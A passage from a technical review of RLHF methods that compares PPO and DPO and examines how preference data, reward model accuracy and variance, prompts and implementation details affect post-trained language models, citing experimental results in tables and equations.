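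| Reward model | Narrow to mixed data, 70B | −1.0 |
| Prompts | UltraFeedback to remixed, 70B narrow reward model | −0.4 |
| Prompts | The same change on Llama 3 | −6.9 |

The lower places in the ranking are even less certain. On Llama 3, the larger reward model helped slightly more than switching from DPO to PPO, while changing the prompts had a larger effect than either but made results worse. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. In maths, Ivison and colleagues report gains of up to 2.5 points from PPO and up to 5 from a larger reward model, which puts the reward model ahead of the algorithm.

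Geneticists met this problem when they tried to divide the variation in a trait between genes and environment. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, argued that such a division describes only the population studied. Genes may appear to explain little because they hardly affect the trait, or because the individuals in the sample happen to be genetically alike. The share assigned to each cause changes with the sample, even if the underlying biology stays the same. Lewontin gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, dividing the credit makes no sense.

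His warning applies to the reward models. All four had trained on UltraFeedback pairs, and the main comparison used UltraFeedback prompts, so the models may have agreed on much of what they scored. The small differences between the policies could mean that reward models matter little, or that these four were too similar on those prompts. Ivison and colleagues' GSM8K experiment supports the second explanation, because the choice of reward model mattered a great deal on unfamiliar prompts.

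Ranking data above reward models is also difficult because, in PPO, the preference labels reach the policy only through the reward model. When Ivison and colleagues moved PPO from Chatbot Arena data to UltraFeedback, the overall score rose by 6.3 points, but inside the PPO run only the reward model and the prompts had changed. The study counts this gain as an effect of data, yet it counts switching the reward model from narrow to mixed training pairs as an effect of the reward model. If both were counted as reward model effects, reward models would rank first.

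The choice of levels affects how large a component's effect appears. NIST, the US standards institute, advises engineers to be "bold, but not foolish" when setting the low and high values of each factor in an experiment. Chatbot Arena 2024 is a bold choice for the low value, since few developers would knowingly use data that lowers safety by 34 points. The practical value of better data depends on what a developer would otherwise have used.

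Ivison and colleagues did not test every combination. They crossed algorithm with dataset on Llama 2, and crossed reward model size, reward model data and prompts within PPO. They did not cross base model with dataset, so their results don't show whether PPO's lead also varies by dataset on Llama 3. Plain DPO has no separate reward model or unlabelled prompts to vary. The study did not include online DPO, which could have helped separate the effect of PPO's fresh responses from that of its loss.

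Tuning can also affect results more than the other factors do. The Allen Institute compared PPO and DPO again in *Tulu 3* (2024), using a newer base model and again training on UltraFeedback. The SFT model scored 55.7, standard DPO 55.2 and PPO either 54.5 or 55.5, depending on the KL penalty, so neither method improved on the SFT model. A version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response scored 57.3 with the best settings tried and 46.8 with the worst. This 10.5-point difference, with the loss and dataset fixed, is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the fourteen datasets in the 2024 study. The institute kept the length-normalised loss for *Olmo 3* (2025).

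A second comparison in *Tulu 3* used a later mix of preference data, with the same prompts for both algorithms. PPO scored about the same as DPO or slightly lower, and it took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. The developers had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and thought more tuning might well have raised PPO's score.

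## Later tests of preference data, reward models and prompts

Ivison and colleagues compared whole datasets, which differ in several ways at once. Most later experiments changed only the reward model, the prompts or a single property of the data. Several started from the same model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, so their results are easier to compare.

### Chosen and rejected responses

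Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the chosen and rejected responses in preference pairs separately. They collected responses to 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model and kept five per prompt, graded from best to worst. They trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with DPO, either keeping the best response as the chosen one and varying the rejected one, or keeping the worst as the rejected one and varying the chosen one. Each figure below averages three runs, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

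| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
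| Low / worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Raising the quality of the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while lowering the quality of the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response has the dominant effect. The gap is smaller on TruthfulQA, where the same changes added 6.1 and 3.5 points, and disappears on GSM8K, where they added 1.1 and 1.4. Pan and colleagues also report no consistent trend as the quality of the rejected response changes, but on UltraFeedback the AlpacaEval 2 score rises at every step as the rejected response gets worse.

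A second experiment separated the quality of the chosen response from its lead over the rejected one. With the lead held nearly constant, better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. With the chosen responses held identical, a wider lead added only 0.8 to 1.4. Per unit of reward-model score, that is 2.3 to 4.0 points for chosen quality and 0.3 to 0.9 for the lead. (A third comparison puts the value of a wider lead at 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the chosen responses also improved there, despite the label saying that their quality was constant.)

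The theory behind these experiments treats DPO as a classifier that sees two responses and guesses which one was chosen. Suppose chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. The best possible guess compares the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ for the two responses. Setting DPO's implicit reward equal to the logarithm of that ratio gives the policy that minimises the loss:

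$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Halving a response's probability under $\pi_l$ has the same effect in this formula as doubling it under $\pi_w$, so the formula alone does not favour the chosen side. Pan and colleagues' argument for an imbalance also depends on the premise that rejected distributions differ mostly in regions where chosen responses are rare. How closely real datasets match this premise has to be tested empirically.

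Much of the AlpacaEval gain seems to come from imitating good answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the best responses, with no rejected ones, scored 35.8, close to DPO's 36.5. DPO's lead was larger on TruthfulQA (62.2 against 57.1) and MMLU (64.8 against 61.6).

### Learning from pairs of weak responses

Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a DPO-trained policy to write much better responses than the chosen ones. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, constructed cases where it does. Their simplest test counted bold section headings, which Llama 3.2 3B Instruct uses 5.9 times per response on average. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. DPO with the labels reversed lowered the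 average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings in each response left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The policy had learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond the heading counts in the data, which also shows how weakly the DPO loss restrained it.

Gains on ordinary benchmarks were much smaller. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, then trained it with DPO to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2 instead, and supervised fine-tuning on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The result is relevant to PPO, which also has to learn from responses the policy can already write, because ranking such responses can improve the policy even when copying them does not.

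The largest test used Tülu 3 8B SFT and the 271,000 prompts of the original Tülu 3 preference data. The original developers had GPT-4o pick the best answers from a pool that included 70-billion-parameter models. Geng and colleagues instead used no judge and took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Their policy matched the original's average over 11 benchmarks. They found that the chosen responses need only be about as good as the policy's own. Above that threshold, the result depended mostly on the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses.

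That is close to the opposite of Pan and colleagues' conclusion, though both teams started from the same SFT model. The choice of benchmark probably explains part of the conflict. Pan and colleagues relied mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where imitating strong models raises scores, whereas Geng and colleagues averaged over maths, knowledge, coding and other tests. The teams also measured response quality differently, one by reward-model score and the other mostly by the size of the model that wrote the response. Neither team ran the other's design with its own measures, so how much each difference contributes remains unknown.

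Neither result refutes the earlier suggestion by Ivison and colleagues that careful labels matter more than strong response writers. Pan and colleagues used one reward model to pick every winner, so no pair was mislabelled by that model's standard, and their experiment couldn't detect an effect of label accuracy. More accurate labelling also raises the quality of the chosen responses, because the labeller picks a better response from the same set. Separating the two effects would require flipping a known share of the labels at each level of chosen quality.

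*AIR* (2025) warns that gains credited to better annotation may come from unmeasured changes in the instructions or responses. It separates annotations, instructions and response pairs, then adds its improvements to each in turn on 14,000 pairs. The improvements accumulate, as in the Tülu 2 study, so the share credited to each depends on the order in which they are added.

*Tulu 3* found that DPO improved as the preference data covered more distinct prompts, but adding more pairs for the same prompts did not help as much. Prompts not used in SFT also worked slightly better than reused ones.

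### The same datasets under DPO and PPO

These data experiments all used DPO. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained with both DPO and PPO on three Chinese preference datasets, one of which they built. They first ran SFT on each of five base models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, once on open data and once on their own, giving ten starting points. The table averages the ten policies' scores on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark on which a language model grades answers out of ten. Two different models did the grading.

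| Preference data | Pairs | DPO, GPT-4o grades | PPO, GPT-4o grades | DPO, DeepSeek-V3 grades | PPO, DeepSeek-V3 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huozi-RLHF | 16,918 | 5.21 | 5.11 | 4.93 | 5.01 |
| Chinese-DPO-Pairs | 10,735 | 5.41 | 5.16 | 5.07 | 5.07 |
| TaP | 261,874 | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.25 | 5.20 |

With GPT-4o as the grader, the TaP data gave the best policy from every starting point under both algorithms. It beat Huozi-RLHF by 0.49 points with DPO and 0.58 with PPO. PPO had no general advantage over DPO that data quality could explain, because the average gap between the algorithms never exceeded 0.24 and its sign depended on the grader. On Huozi-RLHF, GPT-4o scored DPO higher, while DeepSeek-V3 scored PPO higher.

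The SFT stage mattered about as much as the preference data. Averaged over the three datasets, starting from the SFT model trained on TaP data instead of the one trained on open data raised the grades GPT-4o gave by 0.61 points with DPO and 0.43 with PPO. It is less clear why the TaP preference data gave the best results. It is at least fifteen times larger than either of the other datasets, its prompts cover hundreds of university subjects, and its labels come from GPT-4, while people labelled Huozi-RLHF.

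### Accurate reward models and slow training

The Tülu 2 study found little relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 models (Google's text-to-text models) with PPO to write long answers to factual questions. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones.

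Their design leaves room for doubt because they obtained reward models of different accuracy by stopping training at different points, so accuracy changed together with the amount of training. They also graded the policies with three other reward models whose accuracy was only 70 to 78%, about the same as the best models under test. On two of the three tasks, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more varied scores than the most accurate one, a finding that anticipated later work.

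Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explained how an accurate reward model can fail. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them. Policy-gradient training depends on those distances, and only among responses that the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues measure them by the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - \bar R(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

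where $\bar R(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's own responses to prompt $x$. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has an adjustable number, its logit, that sets its probability. The gradient for that logit is the response's probability times its reward's distance from the average, $\pi(y\mid x)\,(R(x,y)-\bar R(x))$. If every likely response earns nearly the same reward, all these gradients are close to zero.

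Take a prompt with three possible responses, where A is truly better than B and B is better than C. The policy writes A and B about equally often and almost never writes C. The numbers are invented:

| | Policy's probability | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 50% | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Response B | 50% | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Response C | 1 in a million | −1 | 0.5 |
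| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.00003 | 0.16 |
| Probability of A after one step of size 1 | | 50.1% | 59.9% |

The accurate model uses nearly all of its reward range to separate C from A and B, so it gives almost no signal about the choice between A and B. The other model ranks C wrongly, but that error doesn't matter yet because the policy hardly ever generates C. The KL penalty doesn't affect this first step, because its gradient is zero while the policy still equals the reference model.

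Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models in general, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so this lower bound grows tenfold if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. For simple policies with one logit per response, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, provided the inaccurate model gives a very high score to one good response.

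Multiplying all the accurate model's scores by 80 would restore the gradient between A and B, but it would also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Another remedy is to divide the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, as is usually done in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each response with others to the same prompt and needs no value model. But this makes small differences caused by noisy grading count as much as real ones, as Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's published training recipe for a 106-billion-parameter model. If only one of 16 responses succeeds, it receives an advantage of 3.75 whether its reward is 1.0 or 0.1 higher than that of the failures. When the team trained a search agent with and without the division, the run without it scored higher at every matched evaluation, finishing at 64.8 against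 58.7.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as a stand-in for true human preference. They fitted five reward models to its labels, varying the share of pairs written by the policy, and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. The sixth model ordered every pair correctly, but its variance was 0.11. The five fitted models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but ordered only 59 to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. They normalised all the scores to one scale and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, a policy-gradient method simpler than PPO.

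Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass over the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with a combined measure of variance and accuracy was 0.94. These correlations come from six reward models, one of them built to break the usual link, so they illustrate the mechanism but can't establish how often it matters. For the first couple of passes, training on a fitted reward model worked better than training on ArmoRM directly.

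The reward model's accuracy still mattered over longer training. With a fitted reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall, because the policy exploited the model's errors. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. In another test, of public reward models, the one with the highest reward variance for every policy produced the largest rise in its own scores. The true reward did not rise as much, because that model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between starting policies, since reward variance depends on what each policy writes.

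### Benchmark scores, best-of-N and PPO

Best-of-N uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, however close together the scores are. Accuracy benchmarks should therefore predict best-of-N results better than they predict PPO results, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that they do. In most of the benchmark's six domains, a reward model has to pick the correct response from four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results from Tülu 3 8B SFT.

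They then ran PPO from the same SFT model with 17 reward models.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, trained on pairs that match the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, trained on other pairs only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
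| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Reward model accuracy matters up to a point, because very bad reward models ruin the policy. But the nine good reward models differed by 19 points in benchmark score, while the policies trained on them with PPO differed by only 1.2 points. The published figures give a slightly negative correlation between the two scores, about −0.26, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

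The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct led on both the benchmark and best-of-16, but training with them barely improved on the SFT model's 54.1. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward models and the policy coming from different post-trained versions of Llama 3.1. They also found that reward models rank their own base model's text somewhat higher than other reward models do. Low reward variance on the policy's responses could be the mechanism, but they did not report it for these runs. The value model could also be responsible, because developers often initialise it from the reward model, and *Tulu 3* found that this choice affected results when training on automatically checked answers.

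In the same experiment, DPO scored 60.3 with the Tülu 3 preference data. PPO scored higher than DPO with two of the nine good reward models, by at most 0.4 points, and lower with six. These PPO scores come from the best checkpoint over several settings, which favours PPO. If reward model accuracy were the main source of PPO's advantage, that advantage should have grown with accuracy across the nine reward models.

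### What changes with reward model size

A larger reward model is often used as a test of whether accuracy matters. Size changes much else at the same time. Malik and colleagues released two reward models built on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct:

| RewardBench 2 domain | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| Precise instruction following | 44.4 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 61.7 | 69.9 |
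| Safety | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 90.7 | 86.5 |
| Ties | 76.4 | 88.3 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.1 |

The larger model did better only on ties and in domains where accuracy depends on knowing facts or solving problems. It did slightly worse in the other three domains. Knowledge from pretraining probably explains the gains on facts and problems, and it can matter more than size. In maths, reward models built on the maths-heavy Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct beat the 70B Llama reward models. An open 8B model from another developer, Skywork, scored 84.1 overall, well above both models in the table.

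The ties domain measures something closer to calibration, meaning whether the score gap between answers matches the strength of the preference. Its questions have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the correct answers' scores differ less from each other than from the wrong answers' scores. Two models can therefore rank right answers above wrong ones equally well and still differ on this test. During PPO, a reward model that fails it pushes the policy towards an arbitrary one of the good answers.

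A larger reward model may produce higher or lower reward variance. It might separate the policy's typical responses more clearly, or it might use most of its score range on differences that rarely occur among those responses. Its scores may also be on a different scale, which would change the effective strength of the KL penalty. This could be one reason why Ivison and colleagues' 70B reward model worked best with a different penalty from the 13B one. If the larger model comes from another family, the difference in lineage is a further problem.

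To isolate the effect of accuracy, a comparison of reward model sizes would therefore need two models from one family, trained on the same pairs, with normalised scores. It would also need to measure reward variance on the policy's own responses and compare policies at equal KL divergence. Razin and colleagues met several of these conditions, but they varied the training pairs of small reward models rather than model size. The Tülu 2 study varied size and controlled the training pairs, but not reward variance or KL divergence.

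### Prompts under a fixed reward model

The reward model has to be reliable on the prompts that PPO uses. Two of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs show this with little else changed. Both runs used Tülu 3 prompts, and both reward models started from Tülu 3 8B SFT and trained for one pass at the same learning rate. The first reward model was trained on the Skywork preference pairs alone, and the second on those plus the Tülu 3 pairs. The reward models had close benchmark scores, at 65.6 and 67.9, but the policies trained with them scored 58.5 and 60.4. The policy whose reward model was trained on pairs for the PPO prompts scored 1.9 points higher, a larger difference than the full range of policy scores among the nine good reward models.

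Chang and colleagues instead kept one reward model and replaced the prompts. The last stage of their recipe trains the policy with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model, to make its answers concise, helpful and harmless. They considered three public preference datasets as prompt sources and first scored each dataset's stored responses with the reward model.

| Prompt source | Pairs after filtering | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Gap | Mean length of chosen responses (tokens) |
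|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 | 439 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 | 79 |

In training with HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, even though the dataset looked the most promising because it had the widest gap between chosen and rejected responses. Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model could not reliably score answers to the dataset's complex prompts. The wide gap between the stored responses did not carry over to the policy's own responses, which by this stage came from a much stronger model than the models behind many public datasets.

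Prompts with precise instructions or agent tasks failed for a similar reason. The reward model could not detect whether an answer met all the constraints. RewardBench 2 results support this explanation. The same Skywork model scores 94.0 on safety and 96.4 on staying on topic, but only 50.0 on precise instruction following, where guessing would score 25.

Chang and colleagues finally chose HH-RLHF, whose short conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour suit the reward model's strengths. Training on its full prompt set had noticeably worsened coding and instruction following, so they kept only prompts whose stored responses passed a check for missing, empty or degenerate text. They discarded the human labels and stored responses and trained only on new responses from the policy. The win rate rose from 83.1 to 89.1 on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult chat prompts, and from 38.6 to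 53.0 on its creative writing part. Scores on the other benchmarks they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

In the Tülu 2 study, HH-RLHF had been a middling dataset for DPO, which learned from its labels and responses. Here it was useful for its prompts, which the reward model could score. The evidence is less complete than for the reward model experiments, because Chang and colleagues describe the failed runs without giving scores and don't report results for a run on the Arena prompts.

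A prompt can also be useless because it is too easy or too hard. Chang and colleagues dropped prompts that the policy already solved, and usually those it never solved, in the earlier stages of their recipe, where a checker marks most answers right or wrong. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a success rate $p$, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a prompt solved half the time and about 0.05 for one solved 95% of the time. It is zero for a prompt the policy always or never solves, so even a perfect checker gives no gradient on that prompt.

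## Head-to-head comparisons of the algorithms

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average when both trained on the same pairs. Other teams found far larger gaps, in both directions. PPO beat a version of DPO by 19 points on one set of programming contests, while another version of DPO beat PPO by 11 points on a summarisation task. The difference in loss functions alone is unlikely to explain such a wide range. The teams also implemented and tuned the algorithms differently and started from different models, and some of the gaps may be due to chance.

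### A response missing from the data

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO has a theoretical flaw that PPO avoids. Its example has one prompt and three possible responses. The reference model produces $y_1$ and $y_2$ with probability 0.5 each and never produces $y_3$. The preference data contain one pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the trained policy gives to $y_1$ and $y_2$. Both log-ratios have 0.5 in the denominator, so it cancels, and the DPO loss becomes

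$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{a}{0.5} - \log\frac{b}{0.5}\Big]\Big) = \log\Big(1 + \Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when $b = 0$, for any positive $a$. The rest of the probability goes to $y_3$, which does not appear in the loss.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
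| PPO policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that writes $y_3$ 90% of the time can minimise the DPO loss, even though the preference data contains no comparisons with $y_3$. PPO cannot reach this policy, because the reference model never writes $y_3$ and the KL penalty for such a response is infinite. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it.

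The second half of the theorem depends on the zero in the table. A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability. The pair then limits neither DPO's probability for $y_3$ nor the reward model's score for it, and PPO can end up at the same bad policy. For example, if the reference model writes $y_3$ with probability 0.001 and $\beta = 0.1$, a reward model that mistakenly scores $y_3$ higher than $y_1$ by 0.84 would make the 9-to-1 split optimal for PPO too.

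Preference data may not cover every response, but DPO and PPO still assign probabilities to the uncovered ones. PPO relies on the reward model's estimates for these responses, while a KL penalty limits how far those estimates can shift the policy. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

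With language models, the penalty mattered less than the three-response example suggests. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the HH-RLHF dialogues and graded the policies with a separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project. PPO scored 0.718 with their usual penalty and 0.705 without it, while DPO scored 0.611, so PPO kept most of its lead without the penalty. But on APPS, a set of programming problems, removing the penalty lowered PPO's score by 2.1 points, most of its lead of about 3. The clip and the limited length of training still restrain PPO when $\beta$ is zero, so these runs do not rule out regularisation in a broader sense as an explanation for its lead.

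### The starting model

If DPO suffers from gaps in coverage, it should improve when the starting model already writes responses like those in the data. Xu and colleagues tested this on SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response as the preferred one when both were safe, and the safer one as preferred otherwise. Their first starting model was Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The second was the same model fine-tuned further on safe responses from SafeRLHF. The table gives helpfulness relative to Beaver, which the dataset's creators released.

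| Training | Safe responses (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca SFT model, no preference training | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO from the safer model | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7 | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5 | 1.69 |
| PPO from the safer model | 99.6 | 4.47 |

The new starting model raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. Better coverage may explain some of that gain, but the additional fine-tuning also directly taught the model to give safe answers. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues report a safety rate of 52.1% for a Llama 2 SFT model. This is probably the new starting model, in which case about 10 of the 16.4 points were there before DPO began.

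The study concludes that DPO depends more on the starting model than PPO does. The safety rates can't show this, because PPO was already at 99.5% and had almost no room to improve. Helpfulness had more room, but changing the starting model raised it by similar amounts, 2.8 for PPO and 2.6 for DPO. The programming results are much stronger evidence. On APPS, DPO solved 0.24% of problems when it started from the pretrained Code Llama 13B and 12.8% when it started from a fine-tuned version. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1% from the same two models, so fine-tuning first reduced its lead from 13.6 percentage points to 2.3.

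A little fine-tuning may be enough to avoid the worst of this. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1% to 100% of a chat dataset with 207,865 examples, then applied DPO and seven other offline methods. With 5 to 10% of the examples, the methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with the full dataset.

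Iterative DPO addresses the coverage problem by bringing the data closer to the policy. The policy writes new responses, a learned reward model labels them, DPO trains on the new pairs, and the resulting policy becomes the reference model for the next round. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, this closed the safety gap by the second round but left helpfulness near −3, far below PPO's. Fresh responses therefore did not account for all of PPO's advantage on this task. Each round also changed the reference model, which lets the policy drift further from where it started, and the experiment did not separate that effect from the effect of the DPO loss function.

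An appendix complicates the claim by Xu and colleagues that PPO wins throughout. They removed every pair in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe, and retrained with each algorithm. DPO's policy then gave safe responses 95.8% of the time with a helpfulness of −2.86. PPO's managed 94.9% and −8.04, because it often refused to answer at all. The remaining pairs differed only in safety, so the reward model had learned nothing else, and a refusal is always safe. Here PPO lost because it pursued a narrow reward more thoroughly. (The DPO run had the safer starting model and the PPO run probably did not, which may account for some of the difference.)

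### Implementing PPO well

The PPO formula leaves many implementation choices open, and one implementation guide lists 37 such details. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the implementation as part of the algorithm, citing a comparison of PPO with its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). In that comparison, code-level choices explained much of the gap that researchers had credited to PPO itself, as Pan (2026) also notes in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*.

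Xu and colleagues measured three of these techniques. Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which keeps the size of the updates steady. A larger batch, with 512 responses instead of the baseline's 64, averages out more noise. The third technique updates the reference model slowly, as a moving average of the policy's weights. Xu and colleagues added the techniques one after another and used Code Llama 34B for the two programming datasets. The APPS columns show the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved, and the CodeContests column shows the share that at least one of 1,000 programs solved.

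| | HH-RLHF reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

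On the introductory APPS problems, iterative DPO scored 34.2, which was 16 points above baseline PPO and 10 points below tuned PPO. Both sets of PPO runs are simply called PPO, so a reader who saw only one would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, baseline PPO already beat both DPO (0.611) and iterative DPO (0.678), and the three tuning techniques added only 0.012 to its score.

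Xu and colleagues say the large batch helped most, but on the introductory problems, normalisation accounted for 20 of the 26 points between the baseline and the final version. The order of the steps may have affected this, since normalisation could matter more when batches are small. Unlike these two changes, the moving reference model loosens the KL penalty as training goes on, so the policy no longer optimises quite the same objective that DPO starts from.

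Xu and colleagues gave DPO less attention than PPO. They tried several batch sizes for DPO and, on two of the datasets, three values of $\beta$. They trained DPO for two passes over the dialogue data and one over the programming data, compared with five and sixteen for PPO, and chose the PPO checkpoint that did best on validation problems. Training DPO longer might not have helped, since they report that it got worse with training on code. But *Tulu 3* reports a 10-point gap between good and bad settings of a single DPO variant, so a lightly tuned baseline could easily distort a comparison.

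The dialogue results also rest on a small evaluation. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Human raters also favored PPO over DPO, by 45 to 29, but favored it over iterative DPO by only 38 to 33.

### Programs scored by tests

Programming problems allow a cleaner comparison because test cases can replace the reward model. On APPS, Xu and colleagues gave PPO a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. For iterative DPO, they had the model write five programs per problem and used the same tests to identify the correct ones. CodeContests is harder. Its score is the success rate when a policy writes 1,000 programs, checks them on the public tests and submits ten. The APPS rows below cover the introductory problems.

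| | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, Code Llama 7B | 30.0 | | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| APPS, Code Llama 13B | 33.7 | | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| APPS, Code Llama 34B | 38.6 | | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

Because the feedback comes from tests, PPO's lead cannot be due to noisy human labels or to a reward model that generalises better than DPO's implicit one. Xu and colleagues call this feedback nearly perfect, which overstates its accuracy. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) reports an average of 5.16 tests per problem in the APPS training set, so some wrong programs probably pass. However, both algorithms were subject to the same errors.

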